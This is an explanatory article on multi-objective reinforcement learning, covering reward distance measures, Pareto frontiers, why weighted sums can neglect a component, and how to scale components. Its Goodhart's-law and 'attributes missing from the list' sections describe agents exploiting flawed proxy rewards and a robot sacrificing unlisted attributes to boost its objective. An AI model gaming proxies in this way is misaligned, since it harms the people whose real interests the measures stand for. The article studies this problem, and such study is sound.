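# Limiting how far reward components drift apart in multi-objective reinforcement learning

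## What does it mean for reward components to diverge?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. At each step the agent chooses an action, its surroundings change, and a reward function gives the result a numerical score. Training pushes the agent towards behaviour that collects more reward over time. Many tasks have several goals. The operator of a dam wants electricity, water for irrigation and no floods, and a doctor wants a treatment that works and has few side effects. Multi-objective reinforcement learning gives each goal its own reward function, called a *reward component*, and trains one agent on all of them. The agent can then score very well on one component and very badly on another while its total looks fine. To prevent this, researchers have proposed setting a formal limit on the difference between the components' scores, maximising the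 worst component, or combining the scores in a way that favours equality.

More commonly, engineers merge all the objectives into one reward function from the start. In *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) give the example of a reservoir. Engineers assign a large penalty to a flood, a positive reward to power output and a negative reward to every step in which farmers go short of water. They then train the agent and adjust the numbers until its behaviour seems acceptable. Hayes and colleagues object that engineers end up guessing at trade-offs that someone else, such as a government, should decide, and that merging the objectives loses information. They illustrate the lost information with a household robot that has smashed a vase. With a single reward function, the robot can report only that swerving would have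 lowered its expected value by 3.451. With separate components, it could report that swerving would have cut the risk to the vase to almost nothing but raised the risk of bumping into the family dog by 0.5%. The owner can then work out whether the robot misjudged the risk or the designers misjudged the trade-off.

### Policies, returns and the frontier

The standard model for such problems is the multi-objective Markov decision process. Park, Byeon and colleagues (2024), in *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, build it from six parts:

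- a set of states S, the situations the agent can be in;
- a set of actions A;
- transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s;
- a distribution μ₀ over starting states;
- a reward vector r(s, a), with one number for each of K components;
- a discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and not on how the agent got there. A *policy*, written π, is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It gives every action a probability in every state; a deterministic policy puts all the probability on one action. The *return* of a policy on a component is the total discounted reward that the policy earns there, on average over the chances in the world and in the policy itself:

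J(π) = E[ r(0) + γ·r(1) + γ²·r(2) + … ] = (J₁(π), …, J_K(π))

Here r(t) is the reward vector at step t and E stands for the average. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away is multiplied by about 0.37, and a component that equals 1 at every step forever has a return of 100.

Siddique, Weng and Zimmer (2020) point out in *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning* that the components may stand for different criteria, such as cost and duration, or for the welfare of different people whom the system serves. The mathematics is the same in both cases, but the reasons for wanting balance differ, because only a neglected person has grounds for complaint.

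The set of *achievable returns* contains the vector J(π) of every possible policy. One vector dominates another if it is at least as high on every component and higher on at least one. The *Pareto frontier* consists of the achievable vectors that no other achievable vector dominates, so on the frontier no component can be raised without lowering another. The frontier usually holds many points, and an *aggregation rule* picks one by turning the list of returns into a single number f(J(π)) for the agent to maximise. Park and colleagues require f to be non-decreasing, so that a higher return never lowers the number. The most familiar rule is the weighted sum, which can leave a component with almost nothing, depending on the shape of the frontier. Another rule is to take the minimum of the returns.

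A single decision with three actions is enough to show all this, and will serve as the running example.

| Action | Component 1 | Component 2 | Sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 6 | 0 |

There is only one step, so discounting has no effect and the return equals the reward. The agent may also choose its action at random. If it takes A with probability p and C otherwise, its average return is (3 + 7p, 3 − 3p), which is (6.5, 1.5) at p = ½. As p rises from 0 to 1, this point moves along a straight line from C to A. Mixing B with C gives another straight line, and mixtures of all three actions fill the triangle with corners A, B and C.

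The Pareto frontier is the upper-right edge of that triangle, running from B at (0, 4) through C at (3, 3) to A at (10, 0). The direct line from B to A lies below it. An agent that takes A 30% of the time and B 70% of the time averages (3, 2.8), which matches C on component 1 but is lower on component 2. The *exchange rate* along the frontier is how much one component gains for each unit the other loses. Between B and C, component 1 gains 3 for each unit that component 2 loses. Between C and A, it gains only 7/3 (about 2.33).

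In this example, randomising does not help an agent that cares about the worse-off component, because C already gives both components 3. It does help in a one-state problem that Park and colleagues discuss, taken from earlier work, in which three actions give rewards of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1) at every step. Choosing between the first two with equal probability averages (1.5, 1.5) per step, which is better than (1, 1) in both components. *Distributional Multi-Objective Decision Making* (2023) gives the general result behind both cases, that when policies can randomise, every Pareto-optimal policy can be constructed by mixing policies that are each optimal for some weighted sum. Siddique and colleagues add that, for any non-decreasing function of the average returns, some optimal policy depends only on the current state and does not change over time, although it may have to randomise.

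All of these returns are averages over runs. An agent that tosses a coin to choose between A and C averages (6.5, 1.5), but each run ends with either (10, 0) or (3, 3).

### How far apart are two reward functions?

Saying that two reward components have diverged can mean two things. The first is *reward distance*, which is how differently the two functions rank behaviour, regardless of what the agent does. The second is the *gap*, which is the difference between what the agent earns on each component under its current policy π. For two components, the gap is |J₁(π) − J₂(π)|, and for more, it is the largest difference between any two of them.

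Most work on reward distance comes from reward learning, where a program infers a reward function from human demonstrations or choices and someone has to check the result against the true one. The L₂ distance, which is the root-mean-square difference between two reward functions, works badly for this. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) shows why. Multiplying a reward function by a thousand puts it at a huge distance from the original without changing how it ranks policies. If a reward function is instead scaled down to almost zero, its distance from its own negative is tiny, although the two rank all policies in opposite order.

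A sensible distance should therefore not count changes to a reward that don't affect behaviour. Multiplying by a positive constant is one such change. Another is *potential shaping*, which assigns a number Φ(s) to each state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Designers use it to give an agent hints, such as a bonus for getting closer to the goal. Over an infinite discounted run, the added terms cancel except for −Φ of the starting state, which no policy can change.

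The first distance on these lines was EPIC, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, which Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*. It has two stages. The first strips out shaping by replacing each reward function R with a standard form:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[ γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′) ]

The capital letters inside the average stand for states and actions drawn at random. If shaping raises Φ(s), the reward for every move out of s falls by the same amount. The formula subtracts the average reward for leaving s, which also falls by that amount, so the two changes cancel. The second stage computes the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a chosen distribution of transitions, called the coverage distribution, and converts it into a distance √((1 − ρ)/2). The distance is 0 for perfect agreement,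 about 0.71 for uncorrelated functions and 1 for exact opposition. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) describes the result as invariant to scale, shift and shaping.

Gleave and colleagues illustrate this on a grid of nine squares. One reward function gives rewards in few places and another gives them nearly everywhere, but the two differ only by shaping and scale, so their distance is 0. Two others, Path and Cliff, lead to the same best route as long as the agent always moves where it intends, but their distance is 0.27. On slippery ground, the best route under Cliff takes a detour with a penalty of 1 to stay away from a drop with a penalty of 4.

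The EPIC distance D between two reward functions R₁ and R₂ gives an upper bound on regret, the return an agent loses under R₁ by following the policy that is best for R₂. Regret is at most 16K·‖R₁‖₂·D/(1 − γ), where ‖R₁‖₂ is the typical size of the rewards under R₁ and K bounds how much more often the two best policies make any particular transition than the coverage distribution does. With γ = 0.99, the factor 16/(1 − γ) is 1,600, so the bound is more useful for showing that regret goes to zero as D does than for estimating how large regret will be.

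The factor K can also make the method fail in practice. In a maze task, Gleave and colleagues built a reward function that matched the true one everywhere except near a remote "mirage" state, where it gave a higher reward than the real goal did. The EPIC distance was 0.017 when the coverage came from random wandering and 0.00005 when it came from an expert who walked straight to the goal. Yet agents trained on the mirage reward had a true return of −30.4, far below the −5.19 of agents trained on the true reward. Only coverage that mixed the two kinds of movement revealed the problem, with a distance of 0.397.

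EPIC also evaluates reward functions on transitions that cannot happen in the environment. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) argue in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* that learned reward functions are unreliable on such transitions, and their measure, DARD, uses the environment's actual transitions. Skalse and colleagues went further with STARC, a family of distances that first convert each function to a standard form, which this time also removes differences in how the reward spreads over an action's possible outcomes. (If an action leads to two states with equal probability, rewards of 2 and 0 are equivalent to rewards of 1 and 1.) They then divide each converted function by a measure of its overall size, such as the difference between the best and worst achievable returns, and measure the distance between the results.

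A STARC distance is zero exactly when two reward functions rank all policies in the same order, which is a stronger property than sharing the same best policy. It also bounds regret from both sides. A small distance guarantees small regret, and a large distance guarantees that some change of policy doesn't lower return under one function but greatly lowers it under the other. Gleave and colleagues had argued that no distance could do this in every environment, since all regret is zero in a world where actions have no effect. Both claims hold because STARC is computed for a specific environment and EPIC isn't. On 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random worlds, the comparable version of STARC correlated modestly better with regret (0.856) than EPIC (0.778) or DARD (0.782). In a simulated robot arm, sampling noise led Skalse and colleagues to estimate a distance of about 0.9 between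 two functions whose true distance was 0, although they still ranked the candidates correctly.

*Pareto Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Diverse Expert Policy Generation* (2024) applies reward distance to multi-objective problems by including EPIC in its training loss, with a target for how far apart the learned reward functions should be. But a single distance can hide variation between states. Klinkhammer, Yates and colleagues, in *Learning in Complex Domains*, measure agreement in each state as the share of action pairs that two reward functions rank the same way. In their simulated rover teams, a reward for approaching another rover agrees with the team's goal when that rover is waiting beside something that needs several observers, but is useless otherwise.

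### From reward distance to the gap, and not back

If two components pay nearly the same at every step, no policy can earn very different returns on them. Suppose their rewards never differ by more than δ in any one step. Then, for every policy π,

|J₁(π) − J₂(π)| = | E[ Σ γᵗ (r₁(t) − r₂(t)) ] |

≤ E[ Σ γᵗ |r₁(t) − r₂(t)| ]

≤ δ·(1 + γ + γ² + …) = δ/(1 − γ).

The first inequality holds because differences of opposite sign can cancel in a sum, but their absolute values cannot. The second replaces each absolute difference with δ, and the last step sums a geometric series. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the gap is at most 1. The bound is tight because a component whose reward is exactly δ higher at every step reaches it.

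Gleave and colleagues use the same steps in their proof about regret, but replace the worst-case δ with an average difference over the coverage distribution. This introduces the factor K again. For uniform coverage, K can be as large as the number of states squared times the number of actions, which is 4,096 for 32 states and 4 actions. Two components that are close on average may therefore be far apart in the states where a policy spends its time.

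Replacing δ with an EPIC or STARC distance would also be a mistake, because both ignore scale and shaping by design. A component and ten times that component have distance 0, but a policy that earns 5 on one earns 50 on the other, a gap of 45. Shaping one component adds the same constant to J₁ − J₂ under every policy, which can widen the gap under one policy and narrow it under another. In the running example, adding 1 to component 1's return changes the gaps under A, B and C from 10, 4 and 0 to 11, 3 and 1. The gap therefore depends on the units of measurement, unlike these distances, and comparing returns presupposes a common scale.

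The converse of the bound fails, because two components can differ widely at every step and still have nearly equal returns. For example, over an endless run, one component might give a reward of 1 on even steps and the other a reward of 1 on odd steps. They differ by 1 at every step, so with γ = 0.99 the bound on the gap between their returns is 100, but the returns are about 50.25 and 49.75.

The same is true in the running example, where the components conflict. Component 1 ranks the actions A, C, B and component 2 ranks them B, C, A, so they disagree on every pair. With equal weight on the three actions, the correlation between the components is −0.9985 and the EPIC distance is 0.9996, just below its maximum. Yet an agent that chooses C earns 3 on each component, so the gap is zero. If the correlation were exactly −1, the three actions would lie on a straight line and every mixture of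 them would be Pareto-optimal. The correlation is slightly above −1 because C lies above the line from B to A.

Limiting divergence therefore mostly means choosing the policy well and leaving the reward functions unchanged. Components that never differed much would hardly be worth separating, and forcing them to be similar would erase the concerns they represent. From here on, "divergence" means the gap unless the text specifies reward distance.

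### Measuring spread among many components

With two components, the choice of measure matters little. The standard deviation of the two returns is half the gap between them, and other common measures of inequality are the gap divided by some multiple of the sum. With three or more components, the measures can disagree. The table gives five of them for the returns (2, 4, 6, 8), for the same returns with 10 added to each, and for the original returns doubled. It includes the minimum, which is not strictly a measure of spread, because several methods for limiting divergence use it.

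| Measure | How to compute it | (2, 4, 6, 8) | (12, 14, 16, 18) | (4, 8, 12, 16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest difference | highest return minus lowest | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Standard deviation | root of the mean squared distance from the mean | 2.24 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| Coefficient of variation | standard deviation divided by the mean | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| Gini index | mean difference over all ordered pairs (each return also paired with itself), divided by twice the mean | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.25 |
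| Minimum | lowest return | 2 | 12 | 4 |

The largest difference and the standard deviation don't change when every component gains the same amount, but they increase when every component is scaled up by the same factor. The coefficient of variation and the Gini index don't change under this scaling, but they fall when every component gains the same amount. These two relative measures suit incomes, which are rarely negative, better than rewards, which often are. For example, returns of −3 and 3 have a mean of zero, so both measures are undefined.

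Spread can be low even when returns are poor. Returns of (1, 1, 1, 1) have zero spread on all four measures, but they are worse than (2, 4, 6, 8) on every component. A method that only minimized spread could produce them by lowering the higher returns. Checking the minimum return partly guards against this, since it falls from 2 to 1.

The largest difference also has a weakness, because it depends only on the two extremes. It is 6 for both (2, 5, 5, 8) and (2, 2, 8, 8), though most people would call the second more unequal. The standard deviation does distinguish them, at 2.12 and 3. But if the aim is to make sure that no component falls far behind, averaging over components, as the standard deviation and Gini index do, is a more serious weakness. If ninety-nine components have a return of 5 and one has a return of 0, the standard deviation is about 0.5 and the Gini index is 0.01. Both are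 close to 0, the value for perfect balance, while the largest difference is 5.

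## Why can a weighted sum neglect one component?

A weighted sum multiplies each return by a fixed weight and adds the results. With weight w on component 1 and 1 − w on component 2, action A of the running example scores 10w, B scores 4(1 − w), and C scores 3 whatever the weights. With equal weights, A scores 5, B scores 2 and C scores 3, so the agent chooses A and component 2's return is 0. C beats A only if w is below 0.30, and beats B only if w is above 0.25.

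| Weight on component 1 | Best action | Returns | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.25 | B | (0, 4) | 4 |
| between 0.25 and 0.30 | C | (3, 3) | 0 |
| above 0.30 | A | (10, 0) | 10 |

Maximizing a weighted sum can drive component 2 to 0 even when that component has most of the weight. At w = 0.35, component 2 has nearly twice the weight of component 1, yet A scores 3.5, C scores 3 and B scores 2.6. The weights determine how much of one component the agent will give up for a unit of the other, but the shape of the frontier determines how much of each it ends up with. Moving from C towards A adds 7/3 units of component 1 for each unit of component 2 lost, which raises the sum if 7w/3 > 1 − w, or w > 0.30. This rate is constant along the edge, so if the first step raises the sum, every later step does too, and the agent stops only when component 2 reaches 0.

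In a drawing of the achievable set, points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line. Maximising the sum means sliding that line outwards until it is about to leave the set. If the set has straight edges, the line last touches it at a corner, or along a whole edge if that edge is parallel to the line. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that the achievable vectors form a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces, whose corners all belong to deterministic policies. It also shows that the best policy under any strictly increasing rule is a mixture of at most K of these policies. Maximising a weighted sum never requires a mixture, because at least one corner is always among the best points.

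At exactly w = 0.30, every mixture of A and C scores 3, so (3, 3), (6.5, 1.5) and (10, 0) are tied. An engineer who wants (6.5, 1.5) cannot get it reliably by tuning the weight, because a slight change in either direction makes A alone or C alone optimal.

None of this happens on a well-rounded frontier. If the achievable returns filled a quarter of a disc with radius 10, equal weights would choose (7.07, 7.07) and w = 0.6 would choose (8.32, 5.55), so the gap would change gradually with the weights. A weighted sum neglects a component when the exchange rate stays nearly constant as that component falls. Engineers use weighted sums widely, including to train language models, but they seldom know in advance whether the rate will behave this way. Neglect isn't always a mistake. A has the highest total, and there are moral and decision-theoretic arguments for choosing it, which belong in a discussion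 of the costs of equality.

### Outcomes that no weights can reach

Some weights choose C only because it lies slightly above the line from B to A. If C is replaced with an action C′ that gives (2.5, 2.5), no weights choose C′, because it scores 2.5 at every w while the better of A and B always scores at least about 2.86. An agent that may randomise loses nothing on average by missing C′, since taking A with probability 2/7 and B otherwise averages about (2.86, 2.86), which dominates C′. If the policy has to be deterministic, no weighted sum selects C′, even though it is Pareto-optimal, has no gap between its components and has the highest minimum of the three actions.

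*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) distinguishes the Pareto frontier from the convex hull, which contains only the policies that are best for some choice of weights. According to *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024), trying all weights recovers every Pareto-optimal policy when policies can randomise, but may miss some when they cannot. A policy counts as recovered even if it only ever ties for best, as the point (6.5, 1.5) does with the rest of its edge.

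Deterministic policies matter in practice because common algorithms such as Q-learning estimate each action's value and take the action with the best one. Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, tested this kind of learner on Deep Sea Treasure, a simulated world where a submarine looks for treasure. Each step carries a penalty of 1, and more distant treasures are worth more. Their version has ten Pareto-optimal outcomes on a frontier that curves inwards. They trained the agent with 11 weightings, for 400,000 steps each, and averaged the results over ten trials. With the weighted sum, the agent found only the two extreme outcomes, with discounted returns of (1, −1) for the nearest treasure and (18.61, −8.64) for the farthest.

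Pareto Q-learning, which compares vectors directly and needs no weights, found nine of the ten outcomes. The Chebyshev rule found three, more than the weighted sum. It picks the action whose largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point is smallest, so it resembles the max-min rule. The area that the discovered outcomes cover, a common summary score, was only slightly lower for the weighted sum (777.66) than for the full frontier (801.84).

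Missing these outcomes is a loss only if the agent cannot randomise. One of the ten is (6.78, −7.46). An agent that went for the farthest treasure on 33% of dives and the nearest on the rest would average (6.78, −3.51), which is the same treasure for less than half the time penalty, although each single dive would still end at one of the extremes.

A nonlinear rule does not always fix this. In a second world, with three objectives and an unknown frontier, Shah and Jeewa found that the weighted sum beat the Chebyshev rule on the same kind of score, 71.38 to 49. *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes an agent that should finish quickly while keeping another objective above a threshold, in a world with random outcomes. The policy that does this best lies off the convex hull, so no weighted sum can reach it. A learner with the threshold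 built in also missed it; it compared the average values of single actions and settled on a policy that the intended one Pareto-dominates.

### Goodhart's law and the case for balance

Apart from geometry, AI safety provides another argument for balance. Reward components usually stand in for something harder to measure, as clicks do for a reader's interest. According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A weak optimiser might raise clicks by showing better articles, but a strong one will also find ways to raise them without interesting readers.

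The error in the measure can be small. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example with an instrumental goal on the way to a final goal worth M. After reaching the final goal, the agent has to spend a very long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. If the designer's reward is correct except that it also gives M/20 for being at the instrumental goal, the agent gets the highest average reward by staying there and never going on to the final goal.

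A rule that favours the lagging components should limit this neglect. Once a component is high, raising it further adds little to the score, so the agent works on the others before it has to exploit flaws in how the first is measured. This works only if the measures fail in different ways, because an exploit that raises every component at once leaves none lagging.

Whether balancing helps also depends on which measure is wrong. Suppose that in the running example the reward for component 1 exaggerates A, whose true value there is 2. The plain sum picks A and gets a true result of (2, 0), while a rule that favours the worse-off component picks C and gets (3, 3). Now suppose instead that the error is in component 2, and C's true value there is 0. The balancing agent still picks C and gets a true result of (3, 0), when A would have given it (10, 0). Balancing therefore helps against errors that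 grow as a score rises. It can make the result worse when the lagging measure is the faulty one, and the max-min rule optimizes only the lagging measure. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas, who design aggregation rules of this kind for AI safety, use the Goodhart argument as motivation but did not test it.

### Attributes missing from the list

Balance can only protect what the designer has listed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a theorem about the rest. A human cares about L attributes of the world, and a robot has an objective that mentions only J of them, with J < L. They assume that:

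- the human's utility U is continuous and rises with every attribute;
- a state s of the world is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is continuous and also rises with every attribute, so that attributes compete for resources;
- each attribute k has a floor b_k;
- the robot's objective is continuous, rises with every attribute it mentions and ignores the others;
- the robot keeps improving its objective, through feasible states, until it approaches the highest feasible value.

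If the world then settles into a final state, every unlisted attribute is at its lowest possible value, because otherwise the robot could lower one a little more and use the freed resources to raise a listed attribute.

That might still leave the human better off than before, but the main theorem gives the condition under which it doesn't. Suppose that for every utility level u, the feasible states with utility of at least u form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. Then for any such objective, any level u and any unlisted attribute k, there is a number B such that a floor b_k below B guarantees that utility ends up at or below u. The converse also holds, so without this condition the guarantee fails. The condition holds, for example, when utility and resource use both add up attribute by attribute, the utility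 gained from each further unit of resources shrinks towards zero, and raising an attribute always takes a non-negligible amount of resources.

These assumptions don't require the objective to be a sum. Any continuous rule that rises with every listed component satisfies them, however strongly it favours equality. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a recommender system with four attributes (advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being). The human's utility is the sum of the attributes, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. In their simulation, utility first rose and eventually fell below its starting level, whichever two attributes the objective listed.

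In a version where no attribute can go below 0, the world starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), a total of 16. The robot's objective includes only the first two attributes, and the robot keeps the gap between them at zero as both rise about sevenfold. If the other two fall together, the world passes through (5, 5, 5, 5), where the total peaks at 20, and ends at about (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0), where the total is 14.14. Applying the max-min rule to the same two attributes leads to the same end state. Maximizing the plain sum of all four would stop the robot at (5, 5, 5, 5), because this frontier is rounded. In this example, including every attribute in the objective does more for balance than the choice of rule.

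Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore look for remedies outside the objective's formula. The robot could hold every unlisted attribute constant, though they concede this is hard when nobody has a full list of those attributes. Or the human could revise the list as the world changes, so that it keeps naming the attributes that matter most. Revising the list raises utility as long as the robot wastes no resources and moves slowly enough for the human to keep up.

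### Is one reward enough?

Some researchers doubt that reward components need separate treatment. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) propose that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of a single numerical reward. For example, an agent that earns +1 for every round pebble it collects might learn to navigate, use tools and persuade people in order to collect more. They accept that an agent can have several goals, but hold that one reward can represent weighted combinations of them, and that multi-objective methods are solutions to special cases. Richard Sutton, one of the paper's co-authors, told Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley in 2015 that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem", as they recall in *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*.

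Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) reply in *Scalar reward is not enough* that a linear weighting cannot reach outcomes in the inward-curving parts of a frontier. They add that no single number can represent a lexicographic order, in which any gain on one objective outweighs every possible gain on another. (With only finitely many outcomes, a large enough weight can represent this order, so the limitation matters when returns vary continuously.) They also reverse the claim about generality, arguing that vector rewards are more general because a single reward is a vector with one entry. They compare the pebble collector to the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which a superintelligent agent uses up all available resources to make paperclips.

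An agent that applies a nonlinear function to several rewards still maximises one number, so it arguably has one objective. Whether a single reward could replace the vector depends on where the agent applies the function.

An objective may apply a welfare function, such as the minimum, to the returns within each run and then average over runs, which gives *average welfare*. A single reward can express this objective. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) treats a goal as a ranking of probability distributions over histories, where a history is the full record of what the agent observed and did. If the ranking satisfies the four standard axioms of expected utility theory, some utility function on histories reproduces it, and the reward for each step is the change in utility from that step. The minimum of the returns in a run is one such utility. In general,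 though, this reward depends on the whole history. Bowling and colleagues need a fifth axiom to get a reward that depends only on the latest observation and action. It says roughly that putting the same step in front of two histories rescales the difference in their value by a fixed discount.

Dependence on history causes practical problems. Vamplew and colleagues consider an agent that should maximise one component while keeping another above a threshold. The second component may cross the threshold and later fall back, so the combined score is unknown until the run ends. The agent gets zero reward until then, which slows learning. If the environment involves chance, the agent's best action also depends on what it has earned so far on each component, so its state must include those totals. Since the agent then has the reward vector anyway, Vamplew and colleagues see no reason to stop the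 agent from using it.

The agent may instead average each component over runs and then apply the function to the averages, which gives the *welfare of averages*. This breaks independence, the one of the four axioms which requires that if one option is at least as good as another, mixing both with the same third option in the same proportions preserves the order. Under the minimum of the averages, A and B tie at 0. Mixing A half and half with B gives averages of (5, 2), with a minimum of 2, while mixing B with itself gives B again, with a minimum of 0. The mixtures no longer tie, so although the agent still has one objective, as the objection says, no reward function has an average that reproduces this ranking, even if the reward depends on the whole history.

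Under a limit on averages, mixing in a safe option can also make a forbidden strategy permissible, as *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) points out. If the gap between average returns can be at most 3, strategies A and B, with gaps of 10 and 4 in opposite directions, both break the limit, but their equal mixture has a gap of 3 and meets it. *The Reward Hypothesis is False* proves that some multi-objective tasks have no equivalent single reward that depends only on the latest step. Even rewards with many dimensions cannot express every task, according to a result cited in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023).

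Vamplew and colleagues also give an argument that doesn't depend on what a reward can express. An agent that receives only the combined reward must learn again when people's priorities change, whereas one that receives the components can learn good policies for many aggregation rules at once and switch between them. They acknowledge that this takes more computation, especially as objectives are added, and that the algorithms are less mature than those for a single reward.

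## On what common scale can components be compared?

The gap depends on the units used, so action C's perfect balance in the running example is meaningful only if one unit of component 1 matters as much as one unit of component 2 and zero means the same on both. If component 2 is irrigation water and an engineer starts recording it in units a tenth as large, C's gap rises from 0 to 27.

Economists face the same problem when they compare different people's welfare. Hedden and Nebel (2024) apply their theory to anything with several dimensions by treating each dimension as a person and its ranking of the options as that person's preferences. However, dimensions may need different types of scale. For example, a count of floods has a true zero, but a score for how natural a robot's walk looks may not.

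### What each rule has to compare

Rescaling or shifting a component's returns doesn't change how that component ranks policies, but it may change which policy an aggregation rule picks. In *On Weights and Measures*, Sen (1977) treats each principle of welfare as a limit on information, because it rules out some facts as grounds for a judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* distinguishes level comparisons from unit comparisons. A level comparison shows whether component 1's return under one policy is at least as high as component 2's return under another. A unit comparison measures how large a gain on one component is relative to a loss on another.

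| Rule | Comparisons needed | Changes that never alter the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Max-min rule | levels | the same increasing function applied to every component |
| Sum | units | a common multiplier, and a separate constant for each component |
| Gap limit | levels and units | a common multiplier and a common constant, with ε multiplied too |
| Nash product (the product of gains over a reference point) | neither | a separate multiplier and constant for each component, if the reference point moves with them |

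A gap limit needs more information than the max-min rule or the sum. Knowing which returns are higher is enough to tell whether a gap is zero, but not which of two gaps is larger. For example, the returns (0, 4) have a gap of 4 and (7, 10) have a gap of 3. Squaring every return keeps the returns in the same order but changes the gaps to 16 and 51, so the second gap becomes the larger one.

If the scales are arbitrary, the result is too. Moulin's *Cardinal Welfarism* describes two companies that share a shop and can set it up in three ways. The smaller company would sell $60,000, $50,000 or $30,000 worth of goods, and the larger one $80,000, $110,000 or $150,000, respectively. The max-min rule selects the first arrangement because the smaller company always has the lower sales, so the larger company's sales don't affect the choice.

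Sensitivity to scale also lets people game the rules. Moulin shows that exaggerating a person's scale helps that person under a sum, while shrinking it helps under the max-min rule. Suppose a team responsible for component 2 multiplies its reward by 10. The sum then picks B, with a score of 40, instead of A. If the team divides the reward by 10 instead, the max-min rule switches from C to a mixture of B and C that picks B 87% of the time. In the original units, component 2 now earns 3.87 and component 1 only 0.39. Rescaling a component doesn't change the Nash product's choice, but that choice does depend on where each component's zero lies. *The Nash Social Welfare Function* (Nakamura and Kaneko, 1979) sets the zero at a reference point assumed to be one of the worst states for everyone.

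If every component keeps its own arbitrary multiplier and constant, and there are at least three options, a theorem of Sen's rules out any method that meets all of these conditions:

- it works for any list of returns;
- it ranks all the options consistently;
- it prefers an option that is better on every component;
- it ranks two options using only the returns of those two options;
- it doesn't always follow the same single component.

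Designers must therefore give something up or bring in more information, though rough information may be enough. In *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability*, Sen (1970) objected that earlier work had considered only either full comparability or none. In the running example, a designer might know only that a unit of component 2 is worth between one and two units of component 1. A has the highest sum at every rate in that range, because C wins only if a unit of component 2 is worth between about 2.33 and 3 units of component 1.

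### Four ways to set the scale

The table applies four common scales to the running example. The baseline policy chooses each of the three actions with equal probability, and the targets are 4 for component 1 and 3 for component 2. The last column gives, in original units, the point on the frontier where the two scaled returns are equal. The max-min rule would choose this point.

| Scale | Formula for component k | A | B | C | Sum picks | Equal at |
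|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | J_k | (10, 0) | (0, 4) | (3, 3) | A | (3, 3) |
| Range | (J_k − worst_k)/(best_k − worst_k) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0.3, 0.75) | C | (5.17, 2.07) |
| Variance | (J_k − mean_k)/σ_k | (1.35, −1.37) | (−1.03, 0.98) | (−0.32, 0.39) | C | (4.45, 2.38) |
| Baseline | J_k − baseline_k | (5.67, −2.33) | (−4.33, 1.67) | (−1.33, 0.67) | A | (4.40, 2.40) |
| Targets | J_k/target_k | (2.5, 0) | (0, 1.33) | (0.75, 1) | A | (3.64, 2.73) |

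Scaling by **range** here divides each component by its own best return, because the worst return on both is 0. C now has the highest sum, though only by 1.05 to 1. In the original units, this scaling is equivalent to a weight of 0.286 on component 1, inside the narrow band from 0.25 to 0.30 where C wins. Economists call the method relative utilitarianism. Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, derive it as the only method that satisfies a set of weakened versions of Arrow's conditions for social choice. Karni and Weymark (2024) derive it by adding an impartiality condition for cases where two people have opposed preferences of equal strength and everyone else is indifferent.

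C had no gap before, but it now has one of 0.45. To equalise the scaled returns, the agent has to take A about 31% of the time and C otherwise, which gives each component about 0.52 of its best. This is the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) derived from four axioms for two-person bargaining in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*. It is the efficient point where every party receives the same fraction of its largest possible gain. Moulin shows that with n parties, each gets at least 1/n of that gain. Maximising the sum of scaled returns doesn't guarantee this, since it selects C, which gives component 1 only 0.3. Maximising the Nash product does guarantee it. The agent then takes A 29% of the time, for scaled returns of (0.5, 0.54). This solution lies between the other two, which agrees with a general result by Cao that Rachmilevitch cites.

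Range scaling requires knowing each component's best return, which usually takes a separate training run per component. If the run for component 1 stops early and gives a best return of 5 instead of 10, the supposedly equal point moves to (3.49, 2.79), which lowers component 1's return. The method also treats the full range of every component as equally important. A component for passenger comfort then counts as much as one for avoiding crashes, and a component that hardly varies is scaled up until it counts as much as the rest.

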